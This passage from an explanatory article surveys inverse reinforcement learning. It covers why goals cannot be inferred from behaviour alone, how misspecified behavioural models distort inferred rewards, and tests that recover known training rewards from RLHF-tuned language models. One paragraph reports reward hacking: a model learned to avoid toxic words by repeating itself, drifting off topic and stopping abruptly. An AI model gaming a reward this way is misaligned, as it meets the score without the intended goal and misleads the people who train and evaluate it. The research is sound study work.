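| To step left, with reward log π | Boltzmann, β = 1, looking one step ahead | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Swapping the fruits rules out at most two of the explanations, and it can't distinguish the apple-seeker from the perverse pear-seeker. Adding an empty side passage off cell 3 would. The apple-seeker would still step left 79% of the time, while the pear-seeker would step left 47% of the time and enter the passage just as often, since both moves take it away from the pear. But a more thoroughly perverse agent could have the apple-seeker's reward function with every sign reversed, and reverse the signs again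 before planning. No change to the environment can distinguish this agent from the apple-seeker, because the two always behave identically.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" to mean the mapping from a reward function to the agent's policy, including all of the agent's biases and mistakes. For any reward function and any policy, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can return the same policy for every reward function. An observer who knows the whole policy but nothing about the planner therefore can't rule out any reward function. Whatever a helper then does on the agent's behalf, there is a reward function under which the loss from its actions is at least half the largest loss that any policy could cause.

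When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The last two explanations in the table need only the policy's program and a line or two more, so they are among the simplest possible.

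A description of a person that other people would accept as reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of the result but don't prove it, since "reasonable" has no formal definition. The argument is weaker for an agent as simple as the apple-seeker, whose sensible description may be as short as the others. Even then, simplicity doesn't single out the sensible description, because the one with both signs reversed is just as short. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

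Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a sensible attempt to satisfy them. These beliefs can't come from observation alone. One example is the assumption that β is positive, which rules out the perverse pear-seeker.

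Few people would dispute that assumption, but other assumptions are more open to dispute. Someone who resolves to quit smoking but keeps smoking may want cigarettes and be good at getting them, or may want to quit and be bad at it. Observers with different views of willpower will infer different goals from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They hope that a few assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer an agent's goals.

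Another reply is to look inside the agent. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him. One possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, but an observer who knew what each variable stood for could tell what Alice wants by reading her program. Nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain, so an observer would lack that knowledge there.

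### What happens when the behavioural model is wrong

An observer who accepts a behavioural model needs to know how wrong it can be before the inferred goal is wrong too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) answers this for unlimited data. In its setup, the agent produces its behaviour by one rule, and the observer looks for a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under a different rule. Skalse and Abate call the observer's model robust to this error if the inferred reward always agrees with the true one about which policies are best or, in a stricter version, about how all policies rank.

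| Model the observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann model is useful because it allows for mistakes, but an observer using it can still misjudge an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent values an apple at 2, a pear at 1 and a plum at 0. It picks the apple 90% of the time, but when it makes a mistake, it takes the plum twice as often as the pear because the plum is closer. The observer correctly infers that the apple is best, but wrongly ranks the plum above the pear. If the agent made so many mistakes that it usually took the plum, the observer would also get the best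 fruit wrong.

A wrong β doesn't change the ranking, because halving β and doubling every reward gives the same behaviour. In the inverse planning example, changing β from 1 to 0.1 did lower the apple's posterior from 0.98 to 0.60, but the inverse planner had data from only two steps, and the penalty for each step was fixed in advance, so it couldn't rescale the rewards to compensate. With enough steps, its posterior would approach 1 under any positive β.

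Under any of the three models, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the wrong values. Suppose an agent can have a small fruit now or a large one a step later. The small fruit is worth 1 to it and the large one 1.5, its discount factor is 0.5, and β is 1. The delay reduces the large fruit's value to 0.75, so the agent takes the small one 56% of the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and correctly sets the small fruit's value at 1, will infer that the large fruit is worth 0.83. The observer will then predict that the agent would choose the small fruit more often than not if both were available immediately. In fact, the agent would choose the large one 62% of the time.

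Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. An observer can't tell from the record how much shaping the true reward contains, and shaping that is harmless at one discount factor can change the best policies at another. Any behavioural model that ignores shaping therefore fails for some reward functions when the discount factor is wrong, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes. A similar proof covers wrong dynamics. The discounting result is more worrying because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily.

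These theorems require the inferred reward to match exactly, and Skalse and Abate presume that a small error in the discount factor or dynamics would often leave the best policies similar. Restricting the possible rewards can also help. If the observer knows that only one transition has any reward, such as the step that reaches the apple, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. An observer choosing a goal from a short list is therefore safer than one fitting a general reward function.

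An observer's errors about which options the agent had also matter. A shopper who leaves with pears may have wanted apples and found none left. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that such errors are catastrophic in some cases, according to a later survey by Skalse and Abate. Experiments in *Human irrationality* also confirmed that a wrong behavioural model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

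### Hidden information and long-term plans

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe two common sources of such errors in a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One is information that the agent has and the observer doesn't. Suppose an apple-seeker has read a notice that someone has moved the apple to the right-hand end of the corridor, so it walks right. An observer who hasn't seen the notice, and uses β = 1, multiplies the odds in favour of the pear by about 7.4 at every step. After three steps the odds are about 400 to 1, and more steps would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

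The other source is long-term plans. A student who studies every evening may dislike studying but want to pass an exam. An observer with short snapshots of many students sees the studying but not the exams, and could easily conclude that students enjoy studying. A long record of each student would help, but long plans also magnify small errors in the behavioural model. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and at 0.98 it keeps 13%, so an observer who gets the discount factor wrong by 0.01 can misjudge the reward's value to the agent by a factor of nearly three.

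### Four remedies and the data they need

The remedies below all replace the assumption of random slips with something more specific. Each requires extra data or knowledge and still assumes something about the agent.

| Remedy | What the observer needs in addition | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Model a known bias | Choices that separate the bias from the agent's tastes | The form of the bias |
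| Infer mistaken beliefs about dynamics | The agent's behaviour on tasks with known rewards | Sensible choices given those beliefs |
| Learn the link from labelled examples | Behaviour of agents whose rewards are known | New agents behave like the labelled ones |
| Model the agent's learning | A record in time order, long enough for the agent to learn | How its learning converges |

**Known biases.** Most IRL methods use the same discount factor for every step, which is called exponential discounting. Many behavioural studies suggest that people discount hyperbolically, so that a reward r after a delay of t days is worth

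r / (1 + kt)

where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1 and a person can have a prize worth 1 today or one worth 1.5 tomorrow. Tomorrow's prize is worth only 0.75 today, so the person takes the smaller one. If the same choice is between 10 and 11 days away, the values are 0.091 and 0.125, and the person prefers the larger prize. An exponential discounter would choose the same prize both times, so an observer who assumes exponential discounting has to treat one of the choices as a slip.

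Skalse and Abate cite work by Evans and colleagues that builds an approximation of hyperbolic discounting into IRL, and work by Singh and colleagues that does the same for attitudes to risk. The observer needs to see choices at several delays or levels of risk, because a single choice of a smaller, earlier prize could mean either impatience or a preference for that prize. This approach suits well-studied human biases but is less useful for an unfamiliar animal or program, whose biases nobody has catalogued.

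**Mistaken beliefs about dynamics.** Suppose an agent moves along the corridor using two buttons, and wrongly believes that the right button moves it left. If it wants the apple, which is on the left, it will press the right button and move towards the pear, and ordinary IRL will infer that it wants the pear.

In 2018, Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, proposed learning the agent's beliefs first, from tasks whose rewards the observer knows. If someone has told the agent to fetch the apple and it presses the right button, it probably believes that this button moves it left. The observer can then use this belief to interpret a task with an unknown goal. The method gives each known task i its own soft Q-function, Qᵢ, and fits one set of believed dynamics, T, to all the tasks. It minimises

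Σ −log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ [Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a)(Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′))]²

The first term is small when the Q-functions make the agent's recorded actions probable. The second is small when each Q-function is consistent with the task's known reward, Rᵢ, and the believed dynamics. The parameter ρ sets how strictly the method enforces this consistency, and Vᵢ is the soft value of a state.

One known task isn't enough, because the agent might believe that both buttons lead to the apple. A second task, in which the agent has to fetch the pear and presses the left button, rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the agent expects each action to have a result that one of the real actions could produce.

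In a simulated grid world, ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the rewards of agents with mistaken beliefs, but succeeded when it used the beliefs this method had inferred. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than random behaviour but much worse than the two-stage method. This is expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since the known rewards supply information that behaviour alone lacks.

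Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The method inferred that the players were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When a program replaced each player's action with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, they landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 1-to-7 scale.

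This is encouraging evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but nobody could compare them with the players' real beliefs. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and the slower speed might have helped even if the inferred beliefs were only roughly right.

**Labelled examples.** *Supervised Reward Inference*, a 2025 paper by Schwarzer and colleagues, uses labelled examples instead of an explicit behavioural model. The observer collects behaviour from agents whose reward functions it knows and trains a network to predict each agent's reward function from its behaviour. If agents that want the apple often turn back near cell 1, the network can learn to treat turning back there as a sign of wanting the apple. In principle, it could even learn to recognise agents that act against their own goals.

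With enough examples, and under mild assumptions, the method's predictions approach the best that any observer could make from the same behaviour. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from many kinds of poor demonstration. The labels are hard to find. Researchers can assign rewards to simulated agents or tell human volunteers what to aim for, but people following instructions may behave differently from people pursuing their own goals. A related approach learns the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps. Shah and colleagues tested it in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

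**Agents that are still learning.** Some mistakes are temporary because the agent is still learning what it likes. Someone new to a streaming service, for example, may watch several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees such a learner's actions but not its rewards. Unlike Krishnamurthy's method for learning agents, the paper's method doesn't need the agent's gradients.

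They compare two assumptions about the learner. The weaker one is that it has no regret in the long run. Regret is the total reward the learner has missed by not following the best policy from the start, and "no regret" means that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. When the learner faces the same choice repeatedly, the observer can simply guess that its latest action is the best one. If the learner's regret after T steps is at most f(T), and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total shortfall from following these guesses is at most

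1 + f(T)

The observer can't learn much else. For any method of estimating the full reward function, there is a no-regret learner for which the estimate's error doesn't shrink with time. Once the learner has settled on the apple, its choices no longer show whether it prefers pears to plums.

The stronger assumption is that the learner makes Boltzmann choices based on its current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate converges to the truth. If the observer fixes the total of the rewards and assumes a value for β, it can then find the rewards that would produce the learner's action frequencies. Suppose the apple, pear and plum are worth 2, 1 and 0, β is 1, and the learner's first 100 choices are random because it knows nothing yet. The observer estimates the gap between apple and plum as 1.71 after 1,000 total choices and 1.97 after 10,000, close to the true value of 2. Abdel Sadek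 and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for environments with many states, giving more weight to states the learner visits often.

### Four checks on an inferred goal

An observer can check an inferred goal in four ways, which become more informative, and usually more expensive, further down the list:

1. Set aside some of the recorded runs, fit the model to the rest, and predict the actions in the runs set aside.
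2. Predict what the agent will do after a change in the layout or dynamics, then compare the prediction with what it does.
3. Repeat the inference with other values of β, and of the discount factor if the method uses one.
4. Run the whole procedure on agents whose goals are known, including some that make different mistakes from those the model assumes.

Passing the first check is weak evidence about the goal. All four explanations in the corridor table agree on the probability of every step from cell 3, so they have the same average loss of 0.365 on new runs, and no explanation can do better. Behaviour cloning also passes this check, without inferring a goal. The check can still expose a bad model. If the agent turns back at cell 1 half the time but the model predicts that it will almost always go on, at least one of the assumed goal, the behavioural model and the observer's picture of the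 environment is wrong.

The second check is stronger because a goal implies behavior in new conditions that a habit doesn't. The change should be one where the leading explanations predict different behavior. The observer would learn almost nothing from moving the agent from cell 3 to cell 2, while swapping the fruits rules out half the explanations in the table. A passive observer can't arrange a swap, but it can search the record for runs where one happened naturally and leave those runs out of the fitting.

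The third check is to repeat the inference with different values of β, which needs no new data. Baker and colleagues' best-fitting values ranged from 0.5 to 5, so a tenfold range is a reasonable place to start. If the apple stays the most probable goal throughout, the conclusion doesn't depend on which value in that range the observer chose. If another goal becomes more probable at some values, the observer should report the range of answers. All of these values may still belong to the same wrong family of models. For example, no positive β would help the observer who hasn't seen the notice about the apple.

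Only the fourth check compares the inferred goal with the true one. It is convincing to the extent that the test agents resemble the real agent. Many of the tests described so far are weak in this respect because their simulated agents followed the same model of behaviour that the method assumes.

### Tests on language models with a known training reward

Language models make good test agents because researchers can train them on a reward they chose, then try to recover it from the models' output. The training method is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of which answers are better, then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Most of the studies below use an existing toxicity classifier instead of human judgements, so researchers can calculate the true reward for any piece of text.

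The setting is simpler than most IRL problems because the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action. The observer therefore doesn't need a model of the dynamics or a discount factor. The observer needs to question the agent, however, and usually compares its answers from before and after the training.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy, slightly better than the reward used in training. But the examples used to recover them were already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so the method was given that distinction in advance. They also recovered eight rewards for the smaller model that all had F1-scores above 0.80 but gave quite different values to the same kinds of text, with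 some mainly penalizing toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding harmless ones.

The researchers then trained the original models again on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after training on the true reward. For the larger model, it fell only from 23.7% to 22.3%. This second comparison is a weak test because training on the true reward lowered the probability only to 22.2%.

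Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, measured how far the recovered rewards were from the true one. They scored a set of texts with each reward, subtracted the average score from each score, and divided the results by the sum of their absolute values. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. It ranges from 0 to 2, and two unrelated sets of bell-shaped scores would be about 1.4 apart. Their own method gives extra weight to pairs of answers that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. The table shows three versions of maximum entropy IRL on the 410-million-parameter model.

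| Method | F1-score | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on hard cases, found from true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on hard cases, found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The best predictor was the furthest from the true reward, and the closest had the lowest F1-score, though by a very small margin. This is direct evidence that an observer shouldn't choose between inferred rewards by predictive accuracy alone. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels had the smallest distance, but their results show the opposite.

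Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, kept a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate and updated it in five rounds as they added more pairs of answers. When they trained a model on the average reward after the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and stopping abruptly. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Training on rewards from later rounds didn't cause this, and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. In a separate comparison, fitting in five rounds was about as accurate as fitting in one, but left a much narrower range of possible rewards.

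Training a new model on the inferred reward is therefore a useful extra check, because it pushes the model towards answers the original record didn't contain. The narrower range of rewards is weaker evidence, since Bayesian updating usually narrows the range even when the behavioural model is wrong. When Bou and colleagues also tested their method on helpfulness, a vaguer goal than avoiding toxicity, it picked the trained model's answer in about 73% of pairs, and using a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion hardly helped.

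Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, give a network one answer from the trained model and several from the original, and teach it to give the trained model's answer the highest score. In theory this score approaches

log [π_trained(answer | prompt) / π_original(answer | prompt)]

plus a constant for each prompt. Its correlation with the known reward was at least 0.89 in every configuration they tested. New models trained on it were about as good as the original trained model, with each winning close to half of the comparisons.

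The second result is less informative than the first. The score describes how training changed the policy, so a model trained on it should reproduce that change, much as the reward log π(a | s) reproduces any policy. The high correlation is better evidence, but it is probably high largely because the behavioural model is nearly right. RLHF usually rewards high scores while penalising departures from the original model, and the best policy under that objective has exactly the form that the method assumes. Someone observing a person or an animal doesn't have comparable knowledge of how the agent came to behave as it does. Beigi and colleagues don't claim to recover the exact reward.

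Knowing the training reward is also not quite the same as knowing the model's goal. Training may fail, or it may teach the model a goal that matches the reward only on the training prompts. When Joselowitz and colleagues applied IRL to a 70-million-parameter model whose training had gone badly, the recovered reward was right only half the time. The method may have failed, or the model may never have learned the intended goal. Testing the model's answers for toxicity on prompts unlike those in training would help distinguish these explanations.
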